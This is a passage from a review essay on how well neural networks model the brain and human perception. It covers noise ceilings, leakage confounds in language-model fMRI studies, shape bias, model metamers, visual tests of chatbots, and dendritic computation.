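where S is the variance that the pictures cause and N is the variance of the noise in a single trial. With S = 1 and N = 4, the ceiling is about 0.45 for one showing and 0.89 for the average of sixteen.

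In practice nobody knows S or N. Maier and colleagues analysed several common ways of estimating the ceiling and found that each can set it too low. One reason is that a standard method treats all differences between repeats as noise, even though some are part of the real response if a person's internal state changes during the experiment or the repeats come from different people. A ceiling that is too low makes models look better than they are.

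If this error affects the IT recordings, networks explain less than the usual figure of about half. Maier and colleagues tested their predictions on fMRI and EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp, so the size of any error for electrodes in monkeys is uncertain. The error is probably smaller there, because showing one animal the same images repeatedly comes closer to what the estimates assume.

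Researchers can also set networks a harder task than predicting responses to a fixed set of pictures. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes an experiment in which networks had to generate series of images that would drive a monkey's neuron to 11 different firing rates, some far beyond its normal range. Leading models that had predicted brain activity about equally well performed differently on this task. The experiment extends the V4 work by Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, which aimed mainly to push activity as high as possible. A model that can only find the image that most excites a neuron may fail when it has to produce a response at, say, 40% of the maximum.

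A network can predict neurons' responses well even if it computes those predictions differently from the brain. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined the network that Eric Wang and colleagues had trained on recordings from mouse visual cortex. They showed it moving patterns and studied its units stage by stage, as a physiologist would study neurons.

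The network's middle stage, in which activity feeds back on itself over time, was the most like mouse V1. The early stage differed from the retina because it contained units that stayed active throughout and did not distinguish between patterns. Near the end, the network imitated individual neurons by combining many specialised channels, each with a nearly uniform response. The overall arrangement of the final outputs resembled that of V1, but too many of them responded only briefly. Bertram and colleagues call the network a "partial digital twin" and recommend adding feedback to its early stages and limiting the specialised channels near the end.

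## Do language models process language as the brain does?

In 2021, encoding models of language produced a result that looked better than any in vision. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank et al., 2021) tested how well 43 language models predicted activity in the brain's language network. The recordings came from people reading short passages one sentence at a time in an fMRI scanner, people reading sentences one word at a time with electrodes on the surface of the brain, and people listening to five-minute stories in a scanner. GPT2-XL came close to 100% of the noise ceiling for the passages and single sentences, and reached 32% for the stories.

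Those ceilings were low. Schrimpf and colleagues estimated that models could reach a correlation of at most 0.32 for the passages, compared with 0.82 for one set of recordings from monkey IT. Even a model with a perfect score on the passages would therefore leave about nine tenths of the variance unexplained.

The study became influential mainly because it found that models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.44. Skill at other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, showed no such correlation. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the human language system, too, is optimised for prediction, which helps it to extract meaning. They also found that GPT2-XL scored about 51% before any training, and suggested that the transformer's design might itself be somewhat brain-like.

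### How neighbouring scans leak the answer

Both conclusions depend on how the researchers chose which recordings to hold back for testing. Activity in a scanner changes slowly, so two measurements taken a few seconds apart tend to be similar whatever the person is reading. Suppose one voxel gives these responses to two passages of four sentences each:

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
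|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Passage B | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

The voxel may have been more active during passage A only because the person was more alert. In a shuffled split, researchers pick test sentences at random, for instance sentence 3 of A and sentence 2 of B. A model given only the passage each sentence comes from can average the remaining sentences of that passage. It predicts 5.17 and 2.03, close to the true values of 5.1 and 2.1. If the researchers hold back all of passage B, the model can average only the sentences in A, so it predicts 5.15 for every sentence in B and is wrong each time.

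A language model can benefit from the same leak, because sentences in a passage share a topic and the model processes each one together with those before it. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues found in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) that the 2021 study had used shuffled splits. Idan Blank, second author on the 2021 study, was also one of the critique's two senior authors.

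The team built a baseline that contains no language. It assigns similar codes to sentences that are close together in a passage and unrelated codes to sentences from different passages. With shuffled splits, it predicted the passage recordings better than GPT2-XL did. In a larger reanalysis, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) calculated that the baseline could account for over 80% of GPT2-XL's success on the passages, over 50% on the electrode recordings and nearly all of it on the stories.

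When the researchers held back whole passages, sentences or stories, the baseline necessarily scored zero, and GPT2-XL scored lower than before but still above zero. For the passages, the middle layers of GPT2-XL now fitted best, whereas the early and late layers had fitted best with shuffled splits. GPT-type models no longer consistently outperformed others. Among models that take context into account, skill at next-word prediction no longer correlated significantly with the fit to the brain.

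### Sentence length, position and single words

Even with a proper split, a language model may predict the brain for uninteresting reasons. Feghhi and colleagues tried to match GPT2-XL's performance on the passages using three simple features: the number of words in a sentence, its position in the passage, and a list of numbers for each word that stays the same in every context. On average, these features explained 3.2% of the variance, compared with 3.4% for GPT2-XL.

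Hadidi and colleagues found that features of this kind accounted for at least 80% of what GPT2-XL explained in each of the three datasets. Adding GPT2-XL to these features significantly improved predictions in only about 3.4% of voxels in the passage data.

Sentence length and position also explain why untrained networks do so well. In an untrained GPT2-XL, the fixed function in the first layer turns random inputs into numbers that are positive on average, so when researchers add them up over the words in a sentence, the total grows with the sentence's length. The network also receives a code for each position in the text, which makes sentences at the same place in different passages look alike. Length and position accounted for at least 98% of what the untrained network explained, so its score is no longer evidence that the transformer's design resembles the brain.

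The critique has limits, most of which Hadidi and colleagues point out. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one had shuffled its data. The recordings from 2021 also contain little data, which puts a large network at a disadvantage against a few simple features. Word position may also track language processing itself. In the electrode data, activity at many sites rises from word to word as a reader builds up the meaning of a sentence, and a feature that counts words would predict this rise.

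### Prediction or useful features?

Better next-word predictors may fit brain activity better, as studies with longer stories and more data often find, but that would not show that the brain is built to predict words. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, scanned five people while each listened to about five hours of podcast stories, then fitted encoding models to 97 sets of features from language models, translation systems and other language software.

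How well a set of features predicted the next word correlated at 0.85 with how well it predicted brain activity. How well the set could reconstruct the other 96 sets correlated just as strongly, at 0.86. Antonello and Huth then tried a deliberately absurd measure, how well the set could reconstruct features from a system that translates English into German, and found a correlation of 0.78. By the reasoning of the 2021 study, the brain might process English in order to translate it into German, although none of the five participants spoke fluent German. A simpler explanation is that some features are useful for almost any language task, including next-word prediction, translation and predicting brain activity.

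GPT-2 Small predicts the next word best from the last of its 12 layers. If the brain represents a guess about the next word, that layer should explain some brain activity that earlier layers cannot. But the ninth layer fitted brain activity better, and adding the twelfth explained nothing more anywhere in the cortex.

This result is evidence against the idea that fMRI activity mostly reflects a guess about the next word. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that the brain learns language by predicting, because GPT-2 was trained only to predict, and its middle layers still represent much besides the next word. Antonello and Huth consider a broader version of the prediction hypothesis plausible but too vague to test, and they do not regard their results as evidence against predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from its errors.

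Other evidence for prediction comes from the moments before a word begins. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* compares GPT-2's guesses about the next word with those of people following the same story. The guesses correlated at 0.46 when GPT-2 had two words of context and at 0.79 when it had a hundred. The study also reports signs of the next word, before it began, in electrode recordings from people who had not been asked to guess. Antonello and Huth reply that activity can carry information about the next word without the brain predicting it. Someone who has just heard "salt and" may be thinking about seasoning, and a regression could use that activity to predict "pepper" even if the brain had made no guess. To separate the two explanations, researchers would probably have to find a circuit that computes the prediction.

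*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that transformers predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But neither how improbable each word was nor how much a layer compressed its input could explain why some layers fitted better than others. Shared information about word meanings remains a possible explanation.

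### Does the fit improve as models do?

Language models have become far more capable since GPT-2. If they were also becoming more brain-like, their fit to the brain's language network should keep rising. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models of eight sizes, at 34 points during training, with five sets of brain recordings.

The models' fit with the brain's language network followed their formal competence (their grasp of a language's rules and patterns) more closely than their functional competence (their ability to understand and use language in the world). Recognizing that "the keys is here" is ungrammatical takes formal competence, while working out from a story who has the keys takes functional competence. *Language models resemble more than just language cortex*, a summary of the research, reports that further training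 kept improving the models' functional abilities without bringing them closer to the language network.

We would expect a plateau if the language network processes language while other brain areas handle reasoning, as Fedorenko and others hold. A model that learns to solve harder problems would then be acquiring skills that the language network lacks.

The language network is usually in the left hemisphere, so comparing how well models predict each hemisphere can link grammar to brain fit more specifically. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that models come to predict the left hemisphere better than the right when they learn to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The timing of this change did not match that of changes in performance on any of four tests of functional competence. Sentence length and word rate cannot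 easily explain the change, because the models were compared with brain responses to the same text throughout training.

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, proposes a much stricter standard than a prediction score. A model's features must predict new recordings better than random or scrambled features do. They must also show the same pattern of relationships to the recording sites as activity from a brain does. Removing one kind of linguistic information, such as sentence boundaries, must worsen the predictions that depend on it more than other predictions. Finally, the model must match brain recordings nearly as well as repeated recordings match each other. None of the 146 cases that Jia assessed met any of these conditions.

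Jia's standard is more useful than the verdict, which rests on limited evidence. The largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and 134 of the 146 cases came from one dataset. In the underlying analysis, only 35 of 414 comparisons produced a positive correlation with the recordings, so the models mostly failed to show the basic predictive success that other studies report. Jia also ran the test of relational pattern with one brain standing in for a model, and the brain recordings passed in one dataset but not in another. Because real brains sometimes fail this test, a model's failure does not show that the model is unlike a brain.

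### Who did what to whom

In ordinary text, sentences with different meanings mostly contain different words, so a model can match the brain without representing how the words fit together. Changing the word order separates the effect of the words themselves from the effect of how they fit together. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) gives the example of "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", which contain the same words but describe different events. Brain imaging showed in 2015 that neighbouring parts of the left temporal cortex separately track who performs an action and who it is done to.

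For *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) wrote 108 sentences in six sets of 18. One set began with "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director." Some variants described nearly the same event in more words, for example by adding that the equipment was awkward and that the cameraman brought it up from the basement. Others swapped the roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment." Thirty people read each sentence, usually four times, in a powerful 7-tesla scanner and answered occasional questions that checked whether they were paying attention.

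The researchers used RSA to compare the brain's pattern of similarities between sentences with four ways of representing a sentence. The simplest gives each word a fixed list of numbers and averages the lists, ignoring word order. The second uses transformers, which produce one list for the whole sentence, and the main analysis averaged the results of five of them. The other two encode structure explicitly. One is a graph of the event and its participants. For the other, a hybrid, GPT-4 labelled the parts of each sentence by role, such as agent or location, and the researchers compared the words in each role separately.

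Across all 5,778 pairs of sentences, every approach matched the language network to some degree, and the transformers did no better than the word average. In most of these pairs, the two sentences came from different sets and shared few words, so vocabulary was enough to tell them apart. The results were different for the 918 pairs within the same set. The table also gives the match with similarity ratings that 502 other people made online.

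| Source of the similarities | Correlation with the language network | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Word average | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of the event | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid with labelled roles | 0.070 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4, asked to rate the pairs | not tested | 0.838 |

The study's design explains the negative correlations. Under the word average, the original sentence about the cameraman is more similar to the version with swapped roles than to the longer account of the same event. In the brain, the order tended to be reversed. The transformers fell between the word average and the two structured representations, which suggests that their sentence representations contain some information about roles but give it too little weight.

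The transformers do have the information. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the pairs, its answers matched people's better than any of the four representations did, and the hybrid needed GPT-4 to identify the roles. The experiment is therefore evidence about how transformers organize this information internally, and does not show that they misunderstand the sentences. It also shows why human-like answers are poor evidence of human-like representations.

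Part of the mismatch may come from how the researchers reduced each sentence to one list of numbers. For several transformers, including Llama 3, they averaged the lists for all the tokens, which could blur who did what to whom. Plain representational similarity analysis (RSA) also does not allow the reweighting that improved vision networks' match with human inferior temporal cortex (IT). Most of the models were older systems designed to represent sentences, so the result may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

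More troublingly, people's own similarity ratings for the 918 pairs had almost no correlation with the language network. Fodor and colleagues suggest that rating many near-identical pairs side by side is too different from reading one sentence at a time. That is plausible, but the mismatch still makes it harder to be sure that the scans reflect meaning. The appearance of the sentences on the screen could also have mattered, since the graph representation matched the visual cortex best of all. However, the ranking of the four approaches held up when the researchers controlled for similarities in visual cortex. The ranking is therefore better established than the absolute match, which was weak even for the hybrid.

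### Changing the model to find out why it fits

Most of these critiques identify a possible confound and estimate how much of the score it could explain. With a language model, researchers can also remove the suspected feature and see how the score changes. This is the main reason Toneva gives for treating language models as model organisms.

Language models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex, even in regions that process the basic features of speech. Toneva and colleagues traced this surprising result to word length. Words with more letters usually have more sounds, so a model that represents the length of written words also contains some information about how they sound. When the researchers removed the information about word length, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. They recognised the problem only because neuroscientists already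 understand this region fairly well. In a less familiar region, researchers might have mistaken the same score for a discovery.

Toneva also proposes brain-tuning, which means training language models further on brain recordings of people doing something natural, such as listening to an audiobook. The tuned models predict the brain activity of new people listening to new stories, partly through features other than word length. Researchers could look inside a tuned model for features of speech that nobody had thought to test.

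Testing on new people and new stories guards against the leaks that shuffled splits create, but it does not remove confounds present in every story, such as the link between letters and sounds. Researchers would still have to remove features from a tuned model to learn which ones its predictions depend on. They also need more recordings than a single study usually collects, and Toneva's group is looking for ways to tune models on smaller datasets from several people.

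In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained language models to lose their match with the brain while keeping their general ability to model text. These models did worse on tests of linguistic skill than control models that kept the match. Models tuned towards the brain often did better than the originals.

These results suggest that the features that produce the match with the brain matter for language and are not just by-products of sentence length, but they do not show that the models use those features as the brain does. If some features are useful for almost every language task, as Antonello and Huth argue, removing them would harm both the match with the brain and the model's grammar, even if the brain and the model process sentences in quite different ways.

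## Do networks respond like people when the stimulus is changed on purpose?

Outline and fur nearly always appear together in ordinary photographs of cats, so researchers test which one a network relies on by showing it an image with a cat's outline and another animal's skin. They have now tested networks on many stimuli altered in this way. Newer networks respond much more like people on some of these tests, but clear differences remain on others.

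### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images with style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. One image had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise that limits further processing, and then chose one of 16 categories. Four convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet classified the same images. Researchers summarise the answers as a shape bias, which ignores answers that match neither cue:

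shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People's shape bias was 95.9%, while the four networks' ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. ResNet-50, which scored 22.1%, labelled the cat with elephant skin an Indian elephant. The networks could recognise the objects and textures separately, because the researchers had used only those that all four classified correctly.

ImageNet probably caused the texture bias, since texture is nearly enough to label its photographs. A network that could use only patches of nine by nine pixels, too small to show an object's outline, had the right label among its top five guesses 70% of the time. The researchers then repainted the whole collection in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. When the small-patch network was trained and tested on the repainted pictures, it reached only 10%. An ordinary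 ResNet-50 trained on them developed a shape bias of 81% and coped better with almost every kind of image distortion. Its architecture had not changed, so convolution alone does not produce a texture bias.

### How much of the gap is left

Three years later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. The best networks were now more accurate than people on most sets. Larger training sets helped more than new architectures. However, no network matched people's shape bias, and people and networks still made mistakes on different images.

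The researchers compared mistakes using error consistency, which measures agreement beyond chance. Suppose a person and a network each label 80% of the images correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the images and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, that is halfway from 68% to 100%, so their error consistency is 0.5. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reports that even the best of the 52 networks was only about half as consistent with people as people were with one another.

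Shape bias has since risen to human levels in some systems. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports 87% for ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer, along with the most human-like pattern of errors measured until then. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) went further by using image generators as classifiers, which assign each picture the label that best accounts for it.

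| System | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet (2018) | 22% |
| ResNet-50, trained on repainted ImageNet (2018) | 81% |
| ViT-22B (2023) | 87% |
| Parti, an image generator (2023) | 92% |
| Stable Diffusion, an image generator (2023) | 93% |
| Imagen, an image generator (2023) | 99% |

The 2018 result therefore no longer holds for networks in general. Wichmann and Geirhos complain that vision scientists also choose outdated networks to study. At a 2022 vision science conference, 13 abstracts mentioned AlexNet, a network from 2012, and only five mentioned transformers.

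But progress has not been uniform. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) measured shape bias in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. OpenAI's GPT-4V had one of the lowest scores, and models with larger language components did not consistently score higher. Shape bias may not require enormous training sets. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks trained on at most 1.5 million images with a programme modelled on how human vision develops.

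### Does shape bias measure the use of shape?

Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise without any improvement in recognising shapes. A network that gets the shape right on 8% of the images and the texture right on 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that gets 80% and 20%. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give this example in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* and also criticise the images. When ImageNet-trained CNNs were tested with all their usual labels, they named the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. People often disagreed about which texture an image contained. Style transfer also adds texture to the background, not just the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that erasing the background texture raises a network's shape bias, although the object's shape stays the same.

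The cue a network favors when two cues conflict may differ from the one it needs when they agree. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. When they disrupted local shape by cutting each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces, ResNet-50 with basic training kept 28% of its original accuracy, while people kept 76%. When they smoothed away fine texture instead, ResNet-50 kept 80% and people 98%. They concluded that older CNNs rely mainly on local shape, such as the contour of an ear. With a modern training procedure, ResNet-50 kept 62% after shuffling. A transformer trained on pictures with captions kept 76%, the same as people.

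This comparison assumes that shuffling and smoothing do equal damage. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) estimated the damage by measuring how much each alteration reduced the separability of the categories under a fixed set of hand-designed features. The researchers blurred pictures to remove texture and warped them to disrupt shape. At equal estimated damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that the networks depend more on texture after all. But the result depends on the hand-designed features. If those features capture contours poorly, the method will underestimate how much warping damages shape.

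Researchers thus still disagree about what older CNNs rely on, but the evidence that some newer systems are more robust does not depend on the answer. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, vision transformers generally retained more accuracy than CNNs under both alterations. Jiang and colleagues also used the networks' activity to predict fMRI responses to the original photographs. When they gave the networks altered photographs instead, the transformers' predictions worsened less than the CNNs'.

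### Images that only a network recognises

Researchers can also use a network to design adversarial images, which look unchanged to people but which the network classifies differently. Wichmann and Geirhos show a photograph of bananas in which no pixel has changed by more than 1% of its range. People still see bananas, but ResNet-50 classifies the picture as an African crocodile. Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that no change this small could make a person see a crocodile.

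Model metamers are images that produce the same activity in a network but look different to people. The name comes from colour vision, where a mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light because both excite the eye's receptors in the same way. A network also discards differences as it processes an image. If a unit only adds up the brightness of two pixels, it responds identically to 3 and 5 and to 5 and 3, and no later layer can recover from its output which pixel was brighter.

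Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated metamers as follows.

1. They gave a network a natural image and recorded the activity at one stage.
2. They started a new image from random noise and ran it through the same network.
3. They adjusted its pixels by gradient descent, leaving the network's weights fixed, until the activity at that stage was nearly identical to the recording.
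4. They checked that the network gave both images the same label, then asked people to sort the new image into one of 16 categories.

If the network discards only what people's visual systems also discard when recognising objects, people should recognise the new image. People mostly recognised images that were matched at an early stage of the network. When the images were matched at the latest stages, people's accuracy fell close to chance for all ten vision networks, and many of the images looked like noise. Four of these networks had ranked among the top eleven on a benchmark of neural prediction. The same happened with networks trained without labels and with two networks that recognise spoken words.

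The test is lenient in one respect, because people only had to name the object, even if they noticed many differences from the original. A network could also pass and still lack some of the tolerance that people have, for example to unusual viewpoints. And since images like these never occur in nature, a network could fail the test and still recognise ordinary objects as people do. That defence is less convincing for a network meant to model the ventral stream, because such a model has to predict which images the brain treats as alike.

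When people failed to recognise a metamer, other networks usually failed too. Feather and colleagues infer that each network ignores some differences that other networks do not, and that the task does not require it to ignore. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this by showing that metamers are easier to recognise when they are made to match several networks at once, although the method worked less well with vision transformers.

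Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist images like the altered bananas, made metamers more recognisable than any other change to training, according to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), but it did not close the gap with people. It also raises shape bias and makes a network's units easier to predict from IT neurons. But in the 2021 comparison with 90 people, networks with more adversarial training performed worse on images with random noise, and rotating a picture by 90 degrees halved their accuracy. Because the training makes networks more human-like in some ways and less so in others, a single score cannot capture how human-like a network is.

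### Illusions, hidden shapes and broken outlines

Researchers could test many things besides texture and metamers. In *MindSet: Vision*, Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026), including Bowers, collected stimuli for 30 well-established findings about human vision, along with software for testing networks on them. They tried nine of the experiments on 15 networks, including CNNs and transformers. Most of the networks had high Brain-Scores, and two held the top places.

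The networks passed a test of amodal completion, in which people see a partly hidden object as whole. A square partly covered by a disc looks complete to people, while a square with a visible notch does not. The networks' activity for the partly hidden shape was likewise closer to their activity for the complete one. The networks were also more sensitive to non-accidental properties, which stay the same from nearly every viewpoint. A straight edge still looks straight when you walk around it, but the apparent curvature of a bent edge changes. People notice a change from straight to curved more readily than a change in the degree of curvature, and the networks' activity showed the same pattern.

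Illusions require a different method because a vision network has no output for how long a line looks. The researchers trained a small decoder to estimate sizes from a network's activity, using scrambled figures that create no illusion, and then showed the network the real figure. In the Jastrow illusion, the lower of two identical stacked arcs looks longer. Most networks produced this effect, though some of the estimates were ten times the actual size. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line looks longer when its fins point outward than when they point inward, and the networks consistently failed to show this. Results were mixed for the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks larger among small circles than among large ones.

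The networks also lacked people's sensitivity to relations between an object's parts, as earlier experiments with line figures had also found. People identify over 90% of objects in degraded drawings, such as outlines made of dots. The networks were much worse at this, even though the researchers counted a response as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses.

Biscione and colleagues call their analysis superficial. For each network, they reported the layer with the largest difference between conditions, and some of the human-like results broke down when they looked at the layers in more detail. A network with many layers has many chances to show a human-like effect in at least one of them, so the successes are less reliable than the failures. They have no doubt that networks can be built to pass many of the tests. They did not try 21 of the 30 experiments.

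### An eye clinic for chatbots

Vision-language models can take tests that most vision networks cannot, because researchers can give them the same instructions they give patients. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025), in *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51 visual tests, many of which clinicians use after a stroke. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026, but the researchers ran the tests between August and November 2024.

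Clinicians consider a score impaired if it is more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy adults. For example, if healthy people average 90% with a standard deviation of 4, any score below 82% is impaired. Of the 50 tests for which this threshold was available, GPT-4o and Claude each fell below it on 18 and Gemini on 16. On average, the models slightly outperformed people at recognising objects, even from outlines and silhouettes. They did much worse at comparing the lengths of lines or matching unfamiliar blobs. They could name letters and shapes shown separately, but their accuracy dropped considerably when the same items overlapped.

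In the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study*, Storrs compares the pattern to visual form agnosia, a difficulty in interpreting shapes that can follow brain damage. But people with that condition usually have trouble recognising objects too, and she calls the models' combination of strengths and weaknesses incredibly rare in humans. The models may show this pattern because internet captions name objects but rarely describe a line's exact length or position.

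Some of the failures may have causes other than vision. Tangtartharakul and Storrs cite research on open models in which the image-processing part held the necessary information but the part that writes the answer did not use it well. The type of question may also have mattered, because most object-recognition tests asked for a name while most of the others asked for a comparison. Some tests had only five trials.

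The study shows that a system can be excellent at naming objects without having the simpler skills that people have. Its results cover only three models from 2024, so they cannot establish what the models of late 2026 can do. Some later systems have struggled on a different set of tests called BabyVision. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that the image generator Nano Banana Pro scored 18.3%, and that every generator tested failed completely at mazes and at following connecting lines. But image generators are a different type of system, so their scores do not show whether newer chat models still have the 2024 deficits.

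### Choosing images on which models disagree

How researchers select altered images can create a difference between people and machines. Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, people's accuracy fell by 71 percentage points, compared with 14 for computer vision algorithms on the same images. The team concluded that people use features that the algorithms lack. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a later experiment in which a machine selected the images. The network's accuracy dropped fairly sharply and people's only slightly. Much of the original difference may therefore have arisen because Ullman's team looked for a sudden drop in the algorithms' accuracy at the point where people's accuracy was known to drop.

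Controversial stimuli avoid this bias because researchers choose stimuli on which two models disagree before they know how people will respond. Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte used the method to compare networks in 2020. Kriegeskorte explains it with handwritten digits in an August 2026 interview with the Zuckerman Institute about a new review he co-wrote in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*. Researchers use AI methods to create an ambiguous digit that one model classifies as a 3 and the other as a 7, then ask people what they see.

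Suppose two models both agree with people on 99 of 100 ordinary digits. On 100 controversial digits, which the two models classify differently, the first agrees with people 70 times and the second 20 times. The first is the better model of human judgement, even though the two tied on ordinary digits. To compare language models the same way, researchers can search for two sentences that the models rank in opposite orders of probability, then ask people which sentence they would be more likely to come across.

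The method can also test broader theories. One theory is that the visual system recognises a 7 by its features, such as a sharp angle and a diagonal line. A rival theory is that it has a model of how each digit is produced and works out which digit best explains the image. The image generators in the shape-bias experiment classify pictures in roughly the second way, so their human-like preference for shape supports that theory, but only weakly, because they also differed from ordinary classifiers in their training data and design. Controversial stimuli would be a stronger test if researchers compared two networks that differed only in how they recognise things. Even then, the experiment would only show which network was closer to human vision, and both could still be far from it.

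### Predicting choices without a theory

Centaur, the language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, raises the same issue outside vision. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) draws on an old proposal for a "cognitive decathlon", in which competing models of the mind would be tested on ten experiments and the one with the best overall performance would win. Supporters of a single model of cognition wanted a fair contest because they feared that specialists would attack it. Binz and colleagues count their tests as the equivalent of 16 decathlons and report that Centaur won all of them.

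A decathlon rewards good predictions in the experiments it includes, but it does not test whether a model would still behave like a person if someone changed those experiments. Bowers and others made such a change in their digit-recall test, and Centaur remembered far more than any person could. A theory of short-term memory would have to include something that limits how much people recall, but Centaur had learned to predict answers in memory experiments without acquiring that limit.

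Centaur is a statistical tool rather than an explanatory model, by Wichmann and Geirhos's distinction. Binz and colleagues accept that more is needed, and say the next step is to turn Centaur into a unified theory of human cognition. Centaur could already help psychologists find gaps in their theories. If it predicts choices that a theory treats as random, the theory probably leaves out a pattern, and psychologists can then alter the task to find out what causes it.

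## Do networks compute and learn as brains do?

Besides testing behaviour and brain activity, researchers can compare a network's parts and training with what biologists know about neurons, wiring and learning. They have found large differences at every level, but some matter much less than others.

### One neuron and many units

A neuron, unlike a unit in an artificial network, does some computing in its dendrites before any signal reaches the cell body. To measure how much this adds, Beniaguev, Segev and London (*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, 2020) trained deep networks to imitate a detailed computer simulation of a neuron from rat cortex. The networks received the same input spikes as the simulated neuron and had to predict whether it would fire in each millisecond.

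The team began with a much simpler simulated neuron, which only accumulates charge and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit imitated it almost perfectly. Imitating the detailed neuron well took a network of seven layers with 128 channels each, which explained 94.6% of the variance in the voltage at the cell body. According to *In the Spotlight*, published by ELSC, the Jerusalem brain research centre where the three work, imitating one such neuron takes 600 to 900 units.

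Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, which let in more current when the dendrite around them is already active. Two neighbouring synapses can therefore have a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects, which a weighted sum cannot reproduce.

*Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes human dendrites that respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. No single threshold unit can do this. Suppose the unit fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold t, where each input is 0 or 1. It must not fire when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It must fire for each input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must both exceed t. Their sum then also exceeds t, so the unit fires when both inputs are on.

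Quanta Magazine writes that a modern network needs five to eight layers to match one neuron, but that number depends heavily on the test. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel needed only two layers in 2003, but such earlier studies predicted average firing rates rather than single spikes. Even for single spikes, the accuracy of Beniaguev and colleagues' networks nearly levelled off at four layers, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*.

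The number of layers needed to imitate a neuron also depends on the network's building blocks. The seven-layer network had 9.2 million adjustable numbers. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a model with more neuron-like components, including a memory that fades over time. This model matched a detailed simulation of the same type of neuron using a few thousand adjustable numbers. The layer count therefore mostly reflects how hard it is to build a neuron out of ordinary units. It is also uncertain how much of the neuron's computational capacity brains use, because the simulated neuron received random inputs.

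These results are a good reason not to equate one unit with one neuron when comparing the sizes of networks and brains. They are a weaker objection to using networks as models of the ventral stream, because those models mostly predict firing rates, and much simpler descriptions of a neuron may be enough for that.

### Loops in the ventral stream

Most networks that classify images lack the ventral stream's backward and sideways connections. A model could safely leave these out if people and monkeys recognised objects too quickly for the connections to contribute.

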